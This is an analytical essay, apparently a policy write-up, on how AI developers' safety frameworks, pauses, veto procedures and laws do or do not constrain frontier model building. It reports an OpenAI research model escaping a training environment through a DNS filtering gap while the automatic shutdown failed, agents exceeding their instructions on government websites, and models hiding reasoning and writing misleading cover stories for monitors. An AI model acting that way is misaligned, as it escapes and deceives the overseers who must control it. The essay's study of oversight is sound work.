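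The standard for lifting the restrictions is less reassuring, because OpenAI published it on 1 September in the same post that judged Astra's safeguards sufficient. Nobody outside the company could have used the published standard to predict that verdict. The standard says that a model with Astra's abilities needs safeguards that "robustly prevent" criminals from using it for serious attacks, and that quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes by itself. OpenAI had announced many of the individual measures on 7 and 18 August, so it did not invent those to fit the verdict.

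OpenAI did publish some of the evidence. On a set of prompts designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI also has classifiers, bans and other protections that may stop misuse when the model doesn't refuse. But it did not say what refusal rate would have been too low to release the model, so readers can't tell how close Astra came to failing.

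### Whether a delay of four weeks is a constraint

Campus Technology gives the favourable reading, writing that OpenAI "did not simply reach that conclusion and ship the model". The company found a dangerous ability, stopped some of its work on the model, and then kept the most dangerous abilities from most customers. It also held back a larger training run, which matters more to the critics than a delayed product because it affects how capable the next model becomes.

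The same dates also support an unfavourable reading. OpenAI released its first Critical model 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the designation, and two days after confirming it. By then it had resumed the large run for the model's successors. The framework has no higher threshold for cybersecurity, so if crossing this one leads to a few weeks of engineering and a release, it is unclear what result would lead to a different response. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both limiting or slowing some releases, and that OpenAI was pausing some work, "but neither is stopping".

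Anthropic told Axios that its own safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. But Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during tests, so not pausing could mean that a company has better safeguards or that it is less willing to stop.

OpenAI's strategy did constrain it between 7 and 28 August, when the evidence it had kept it from starting its largest run. The constraint was temporary, as critics say, but a rule requiring a permanent halt at every dangerous capability would apply even when safeguards worked.

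OpenAI could solve the problems in the Astra case quickly. Isolated computers, monitoring, refusal training and restricted access were expensive, but its engineers knew how to implement them. The framework would face a harder test if a Critical model kept trying to escape and nobody knew how to train the tendency out of it. OpenAI would then have to choose between halting indefinitely and interpreting "sufficient" more loosely.

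Outsiders also cannot measure how long the threshold delayed the product. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but does not say when it would otherwise have released the model. The 27 days include testing and preparation that OpenAI would have needed to do anyway.

### The second pause and the shutdown that failed

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model was trying to answer a research question when it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. It used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two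 and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

A month earlier, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity was false. If this alert was of that kind, the run lasted about five times longer than the rule allowed. Regardless of the alert's severity, the shutdown that OpenAI had designed to work without a human decision failed.

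OpenAI announced a new pause on 25 September, covering the training and evaluation of its most capable models and their use with tools. TechSpot links the decision to the escape five days before. Condon notes that it also came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites over the summer, in one case by reposting public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. The AI evaluator Transluce separately reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed that report.

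OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again in future. It also decided never to resume training the model that escaped, and to start a new run with further alignment improvements instead. That is a more serious consequence than anything it imposed on Astra, because it gave up a run it had already paid for.

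On 23 October, four weeks after announcing the pause, OpenAI described in *Securing our frontier model training environment* how it was resuming frontier training. It had moved training and evaluation into offline environments with stronger containment and used its strongest models to look for ways out of them.

The two pauses are good evidence against the claim that OpenAI will carry on whatever happens, since it twice stopped work that it wanted to do. They are weaker evidence for the framework. The July pause followed an attack on another company, and the September pause followed an escape and a series of embarrassing disclosures. OpenAI had not published a rule in advance that either kind of event would stop training across the company. In September, its condition for resuming was also its own confidence, which nobody else can observe.

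### New rules for training runs

On 28 September, while that pause was still in force, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for frontier training runs. The guidelines come closer than the Preparedness Framework to saying how someone could stop a run. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), they cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, and set out a procedure for approving a run:

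1. The training team writes a safety case for the run.
2. Another staff member writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.
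5. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, such as a newly found security flaw, the company follows a plan to pause all the affected runs at once.

The senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews. OpenAI wants tamper-proof records of what its agents do. After a serious incident, investigators should look for the cause in the training process, for example by removing one part of it and checking whether the misbehaviour disappears. OpenAI would publish the findings and warn affected outsiders as soon as possible.

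The individual veto is a substantial change, because leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations under the 2025 framework, whereas a single objection is enough to stop a run under the new guidelines. The written dissent also makes inconvenient results harder to overlook, because someone is assigned to find them and the training team has to reply.

The automatic pause, at least as 卜 describes it, applies only when nobody acknowledges an alert. On 20 September, a person acknowledged the alert within three minutes, and the run continued for hours. OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August covers part of this gap. Together, the two rules would have covered the September escape, provided the alert was serious enough and the systems worked.

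In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) proposes a useful standard for such promises. A company's claim that it can stop is checkable by outsiders if it comes with a named person, a date, a number and a stop that somebody has used or tested. OpenAI's guidelines name positions, and at least one holder is publicly known, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI has used its power to stop, but the failed shutdown shows why McKee asks for a tested mechanism as well as a person with authority.

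The guidelines were also not yet firm rules. OpenAI was still putting them into practice and expected to change them over the following weeks. It said it was working on a framework to codify them. Every person with a veto works for the company. The guidelines give internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, access to the safety cases, and give auditors enough access to check whether the cases are valid. In 卜's account, however, the veto belongs to the senior leaders.

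In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that any procedure of this type will stop a dangerous model. The proposal Westover criticises would require a company to persuade outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and to halt development if it failed. One objection is that checks on deployment come too late. A driver heading for a cliff should not wait until the edge to brake, because the brakes may work less well than expected. Other dangers do not depend on deployment, since thieves could steal a company's new training methods even if it never released a dangerous model.

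OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this objection because they apply before a training run continues. Westover's other main objection is harder to answer. It is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Reviewers will therefore have to rely on judgements that lack a principled basis, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and Westover expects companies to carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

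If Westover is right, a strict reviewer would have to veto every sufficiently dangerous run until someone finds better evidence, while a lenient one would pass most of them. OpenAI's guidelines allow for both, so their effect will depend on how strict the veto-holders are. A published record of the runs they refused, with the reasons, would help outsiders judge this.

### Who assesses the danger

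People outside OpenAI also disagree with the company about what happened to the staff who assess its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had shut down its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, the company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

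OpenAI replied the next day that it had not disbanded the team. A spokesperson said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, and Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

Both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams are responsible for separate subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether those staff still form a team. Constantin worried that no single team now sees all the risks together, but OpenAI can answer that Jain does.

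The work continued after the reported change. About a week later, OpenAI's staff concluded that Astra might be Critical, so the company could still detect a model near its highest threshold and tell the public within a day. That is decent evidence against the most alarming interpretation, although it concerns cybersecurity, where the tests are comparatively direct. It is weaker evidence about dangers that span more than one field, such as a model using its hacking skills to interfere with AI research.

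The reorganisation matters more now that Jain, the head of safety, has a veto over whether training runs continue. She also oversees the specialists who measure dangerous capabilities, so she should be well informed. But if their findings do not reach her, nobody else in the procedure has the specific job of putting them together.

### Google DeepMind's alerts

The closest equivalent in Google's framework to OpenAI's finding of 7 August is an alert threshold, which a model reaches before a Critical Capability Level. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the Critical Capability Level, and that it had accelerated its work on safeguards in response, as the framework prescribes. Like OpenAI, Google acted before it was certain, but it did not need to stop anything.

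Google DeepMind says its safety reports, such as the one for Gemini 3 Pro, contain its full evaluation results and mitigation plans, which its model cards summarise. To tell whether a threshold restrained the company, an outsider would also need to know when staff saw an alert, what they changed because of it, when the governance body accepted the safety case and whether the release date moved. OpenAI gave most of the equivalent dates for Astra, but not the original release date. If a safety report appears weeks after a release, nobody can use it to question the decision beforehand.

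Limited access is ambiguous evidence too. A company may restrict a model because the model is dangerous, because the company lacks the computing power to serve everyone, or because it wants to test the product with a few customers first. In October 2026, Google initially released Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users. Its framework requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, which on an ordinary reading includes a release to a few outside users. OpenAI explicitly tied its restrictions on Astra to the Critical designation. Without a similar explanation from Google, the restriction on Gemini 4 Carbon is not evidence that the model had reached a Critical level.

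This does not show that Google restrains itself less than OpenAI. OpenAI's pauses are well documented partly because its models caused public incidents that it had to explain, and a company that prevented such incidents would have had less to announce. The companies' rules also differ. Google may keep training a well-protected model that has reached a Critical level for misuse, so it could fully follow that part of its framework without ever pausing a training run.

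## Whether the pattern is Anthropic's or comes with building frontier models

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic describe the future of AI differently and have different rules for holding models back, yet all three continue to build them. Perhaps any safety-minded developer would do so for the same reason, or perhaps each company chose how strictly to limit itself and could have chosen differently.

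### The argument for building in every scenario

The argument has four steps:

1. Safety research needs frontier models, because some problems and some methods appear only in the strongest systems.
2. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so a developer has to prepare for every level of difficulty.
3. Others will build the same systems anyway, probably with less care.
4. A careful developer should therefore keep building whether alignment turns out to be easy, hard or impossible.

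The companies have put forward the parts of this argument separately. Anthropic's 2023 essay makes the points about research and uncertainty. OpenAI's Charter gives a related reason for working at the cutting edge: "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". On that view, a company needs frontier models for influence as well as research.

All three companies also make the claim about rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. OpenAI argued in November that a laboratory that holds back alone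 can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of its proposal.

The conclusion depends mostly on this claim. Suppose a company has become convinced it is in the pessimistic case. The table gives invented figures for the chance of catastrophe.

| | The company keeps building | The company stops |
|---|---|---|
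| Nobody else is building | 75% | 5% |
| Others carry on regardless | 78% | 80% |

If nobody else is building, the company should stop, however useful frontier models are for research. If others will carry on, stopping achieves almost nothing, and the company can argue that its safety work is worth two percentage points. The company's view of alignment is the same in both rows, so only the claim about rivals changes the decision. Claiming that rivals will carry on removes the reason to stop in the one scenario where Anthropic's essay called for stopping.

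The two points are assumptions. If a company's models add more danger than its research removes, for instance by making its rivals hurry, it should stop building them even if no other company does.

The table also assumes that rivals take no notice of what the company does. Let k be the chance that they stop too if this company stops, which would bring the risk down to 5 percent. The risk after stopping is then

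0.80 − 0.75k

This is lower than 0.78 when k is greater than about 0.027, so even a 3 percent chance that the others would follow makes stopping the safer choice. In an optimistic case, the risk is 3 percent if the company builds, 5 percent if it alone stops and 1 percent if everyone stops. Stopping is then safer only if k exceeds 0.5. In these examples, when the danger is greater, the company needs to be far surer that nobody would follow for building to be the safer choice.

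Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument after the attack on Hugging Face. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Irving as saying that the companies are not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by carrying on whatever the others do, although all would gain if all stopped. Irving thinks that one laboratory stopping makes it easier for others to stop, and says that the case for stopping alone depends on how dangerous the situation is. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted in the same essay, thinks that the leading US companies do feel caught in a prisoner's dilemma with one another, and to a lesser extent with China. Mowshowitz did not yet agree with Irving, but disagreed much less confidently than two weeks earlier.

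Evidence could help settle this. Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause in September, but that is weak evidence of what rivals would do if a leading developer announced that alignment had failed. OpenAI paused for about four weeks, just after losing control of a model.

Nor does competition force a company to keep racing, as OpenAI acknowledged in its Charter when it promised to help a careful rival instead.

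### How much the companies' rules differ

If the argument determined the wording of safety policies, competing companies would write similar rules. The best collection of these rules is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's survey of twelve developers. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine policies and for halting development in eight.

Those counts conceal large differences. METR includes Google among the eight, but the passage it quotes from Google lists circumstances in which the risk of further development is acceptable, leaving readers to infer that development would otherwise stop. METR also includes NVIDIA, based on a sentence about "mechanisms to pause development when necessary".

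The table below shows the rules of Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon as of December 2025, and later versions, where they exist, for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The last column draws on *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which examined how developers take rivals' models into account.

| Developer | Forbidden action | Trigger | Who decides | Competitor clause |
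|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Developing a "critical" model further, or releasing a "high" one | For "critical", the model would "uniquely enable" a route to catastrophe and Meta cannot reduce the risk | A leadership team | Implied by "uniquely" |
| xAI | Deploying a model that fails numerical tests | The model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, or is dishonest at least half the time on a test called MASK | Not specified, though "risk owners" are responsible for reducing risks | None that Williams and colleagues list |
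| Microsoft | Developing or deploying a model with a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate" | Safeguards cannot bring the risk down to medium | Executive officers or their delegates | Compares the model with existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Deploying a model without appropriate safeguards | The model reaches a critical threshold and safeguards fall short | Senior leadership | Compares the model with public research and existing tools |
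| Anthropic | Going ahead without the delay needed to contain catastrophic risk | The model can automate research or dramatically speed up AI progress, and no rival will soon have one | The company, with board and trust approval if comparisons with rivals play a major part | Built into the trigger |
| OpenAI | Releasing a High model, or developing a Critical one, without sufficient safeguards | The model has a described capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research | The chief executive, whom the board can overrule | Yes, with four conditions |
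| Google | External release, and some internal use, without an accepted safety case | The model reaches a Critical Capability Level | An unnamed governance body | May accept weaker security if rivals' is no better |

So developers have a choice. Microsoft says it will pause development over a risk that it can't reduce, whereas Amazon promises only not to deploy the model. Meta uses the bluntest language, "stop development", but its procedure is less strict. If a model seems to enable a catastrophic scenario, Meta pauses and looks for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it finds any, it adds new scenarios to its framework and assesses the model again. The framework therefore allows Meta to change the threshold after a model has reached it.

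xAI gives the clearest numbers of the seven, and one of them is very lenient. A model that is dishonest in 49 percent of cases on MASK would pass. Still, xAI's rule does well on the second of the four questions, since an outsider with the test results could say whether the model had passed. A precise rule can be weak, just as a vague one can be strict in the right hands.

Some of the firmest promises come from companies that had not yet trained and deployed frontier models. Magic, which develops coding models, promised to halt further development if a model exceeded 50 percent on a public coding test before the company had prepared its tests for dangerous capabilities. G42, a technology group, says it must pause further development if it cannot provide the necessary security, and lists the positions on the board that oversees this. Such promises are easy to make while a company's models are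 far from the threshold. Anthropic and Google weakened their statements about holding models back as their models improved, although OpenAI kept its instruction to halt.

The wording of a company's safety strategy also affects what others can demand of it. In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to pause AI development. Mowshowitz records that Sanders quoted Meta's sentence about stopping development, OpenAI's instruction to halt and Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause. Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge by then, and OpenAI's instruction was narrower than it sounded. Sanders could still say what each company had promised, which would have been much harder with a statement that safety might be easy or impossible.

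### Similar language at companies with other reasons to build

Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have large businesses to which AI is useful, and they are not known for arguing that they must build frontier AI to make it safe. If vague safety language came only from that argument, their policies should be clearer than those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Other frontier developers' commitments generally depend on judgement too. Microsoft will pause if it cannot "sufficiently" reduce a risk, Amazon will hold a model back if its measures cannot "appropriately" do so, and Meta wants "adequate" mitigations. OpenAI and Google use similar wording. Microsoft explains in its framework that qualitative thresholds "offer important flexibility" while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing. That reason has nothing to do with the difficulty of alignment. A company that writes its own rules and cannot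 yet measure the danger well will usually want room for judgement, whatever its motive for building frontier models.

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks also compare risks with those of competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. They think it is generally sensible to ask how much danger a model adds, but unusual to use a competitor's model as the baseline. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

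A company that relies on such a comparison has to establish three things:

- that the rival's model really has the dangerous capability
- that the rival's safeguards really are weaker
- that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk

Each is hard to verify, because developers struggle to measure even their own models' capabilities, and a rival may keep some of its safeguards secret. Total risk can also rise when a second company lowers its standards, because more people then use poorly protected models, and an attacker may be able to combine two models with different strengths. Williams and colleagues warn that standards could slip gradually, or all at once if one careless release led many companies to relax their safeguards.

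Because Meta's definition includes the word "uniquely", this could happen without anyone invoking an exception. If two companies release equally dangerous models and both use Meta's definition, each can say that the catastrophe would be possible without its own model, so neither model counts as critical.

The pattern therefore seems to have three separate causes. Most of the industry sets loose standards for safeguards. Comparisons with rivals are also common, and they turn the claim that others will build frontier models anyway into a rule. The prohibitions vary enough between companies to count as each company's choice. Anthropic stands out because it publicly explained how its plan applies however difficult alignment turns out to be, which gave critics a specific claim to attack.

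### Calls to slow down together

Companies that keep building mainly because others would build anyway should welcome an agreement that binds everyone. In 2026 they asked for one with growing urgency.

In June, Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation to coordinate action on AI, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that putting the brakes on global AI development "would likely be a good thing", if it was possible. In July, Pachocki and employees of several developers signed Pacing the Frontier, an open letter asking the US government to prepare to control the pace of AI development. The signatories asked for the ability to slow development later, rather than for an immediate pause.

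These requests fit the structural argument, but a cynic can also explain them. A company gives up little by asking for an agreement, and as long as there is none, it has a reason to continue. A statement of what the company will do if the others agree, and if they refuse, would be more informative. Anthropic's commitments that depend on its competitors' conduct partly provide this.

Pachocki went further in September, writing in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards. He also wanted commitments such as the Preparedness Framework to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them. But he did not say how long "much longer" was, so nobody can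 tell when a company has been scaling at maximum speed for too long.

In the same essay, Pachocki says he thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is "the need to build defensive systems". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular, because the answer to the dangers of powerful AI becomes more powerful AI. Defence can be a good reason to build, as when a model finds security flaws before criminals do. But if the argument has no limit, every danger discovered becomes a reason to build a stronger model, and no evidence of danger could count against building. Pachocki does state a limit, writing that confidence in safety has to constrain the scaling of AI systems. OpenAI's second pause came later that month.

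OpenAI's figures show how a partial slowdown can leave the overall pace unchanged. In the week after it restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power it allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent and made up for about 85 percent of the reduction, which implies that the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI had restricted Astra to make it more secure, not to save computing power, so the restriction didn't fail. But a similar shift could happen between companies if one slowed down and its customers and investors moved to another.

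OpenAI's September promise to slow or stop unsafe work partly answers the question of what it would do alone. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, the company's policy chief, Lehane (2026), added that OpenAI should not pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely, and that safety standards should take priority if meeting them requires slower progress. None of this depends on what rivals do, so it conflicts with the conclusion that a careful developer should build in every scenario. Lehane leaves governments and the industry to define the safety standards.

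### The November proposal and the warnings from staff

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November comes closest to rejecting the structural argument. Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control (quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They add that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make this commitment. However, they begin by calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and they present human control as a reason both to build AI and to limit it.

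That sentence contains no exception for competition. Read literally, it means that OpenAI would not build uncontrollable superintelligence even if a rival were about to. The proposed limits would also apply if alignment turned out to be easy, because Altman and Brockman think humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The plan therefore restricts building even in the optimistic case, unlike a plan that permits it in every case.

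The proposal does not yet specify when a check would be required. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Developers can calculate perplexity during training, before they know what a model can do, so they could tell in time that it had reached a perplexity threshold. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* points out that OpenAI has specified neither the first threshold nor the evidence a developer would need to pass it. The first check would assess how well people can monitor the model, and OpenAI has found that its models are becoming harder to monitor.

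Six days before the proposal, more than two dozen sources described a problem that could test it. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The sources said these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the companies could fix this, while others wanted them to stop training new models.

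In 2023, Anthropic said that the failure of its safety techniques would be a key sign of the pessimistic scenario. The report describes something similar, but it does not establish that the scenario is real, because the sources are anonymous and disagree, and a model that is unsafe to release today may become safer with more work. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said in its reply what would make it stop. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

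Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but the companies would keep building the models. It would not necessarily make the models themselves less dangerous, since unreleased models carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic acknowledged in its reply to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

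### What California and the European Union require

Law could weaken the structural argument by making a company keep its promises and by imposing the same minimum requirements on its rivals.

California's SB 53 mainly does the first. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces its text, which requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The developer must explain how it assesses dangerous capabilities, reduces catastrophic risks and uses outside assessors, and must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

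But SB 53 largely lets developers set their own thresholds. Since a developer can break the law by breaking its promises, it can comply more easily by promising less. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to delete firm commitments.

The European Union's Code of Practice sets more detailed requirements for what a framework must contain. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic (large-scale) risks are acceptable. The companies still make that judgment themselves, but their risk levels must be measurable, and each risk must have at least one level higher than any the model has reached.

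OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is its framework under both sets of rules, while the Preparedness Framework covers the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The Preparedness Framework calls for halting work on a Critical model, but the Frontier Governance Framework only rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI's firmest promise therefore appears to be outside the document that SB 53 requires it to follow.

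Anthropic also says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it will use separate documents to deal with legal requirements that differ from the policy, including the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53. After SB 53 became law, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, but it cited competition as the reason, so the timing is weak evidence that legal risk played a part.

The legal document is broader than OpenAI's voluntary one, though. It covers harmful manipulation, which is similar to the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped in 2025, but defines no danger levels for it. It does define three levels for loss of control. A model reaches the second if it is about as capable as a human expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by people or systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI calls most of these levels exploratory, but outsiders can compare them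 with its test results.

The European code's rule about unreached levels may require OpenAI to add a cybersecurity level above the highest one in its legal framework. The wording of that highest level closely matches the Critical threshold, which OpenAI judged that Astra had reached in September. If Astra has reached the highest level too, OpenAI needs the new one to comply. The Preparedness Framework has no such requirement.

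On this evidence, enforceable rules lead companies to cover more risks but not to promise more firmly to stop. The evidence comes mostly from OpenAI, and the rules are still new. GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union, so it is unsurprising that words such as "acceptable" appear in both.

Neither set of rules does much about rivals. If each company has to obey only its own framework, a careful company can still point to a competitor lawfully following a weaker framework as an excuse. A common minimum would remove much of that excuse, at least among developers within the law's reach. Lehane asks the US Congress for mandatory national requirements with independent assessment. Anthropic writes in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant developers and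 decide which safety arguments are adequate. Both companies are asking for outside judgement that neither framework currently makes binding.

### What an outside reviewer can add

METR offered a possible example of such judgement on 20 October 2026, when it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

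This is more informative than simply agreeing that the risk is low. If a model is safe because its training worked, a more capable successor might be safe for the same reason, whereas an argument based on the model's inability to cause a catastrophe weakens with every improvement. METR therefore identified a condition under which Anthropic's conclusion would stop holding, which critics had wanted Anthropic to do since 2023.

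METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. In this respect, the methods resemble Test A in the worked example, which could do little to increase a developer's worry about the pessimistic case.

The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the published report could not have discovered this, however carefully Anthropic had worded it.

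METR could not require Anthropic to act on its findings, and its judgement applied to the risk in July. By late November, according to Mills's sources, Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than its public ones. The more capable those models are, the less Anthropic can rely on the reason METR found most convincing, and the more it needs evidence that its safeguards and alignment training work.
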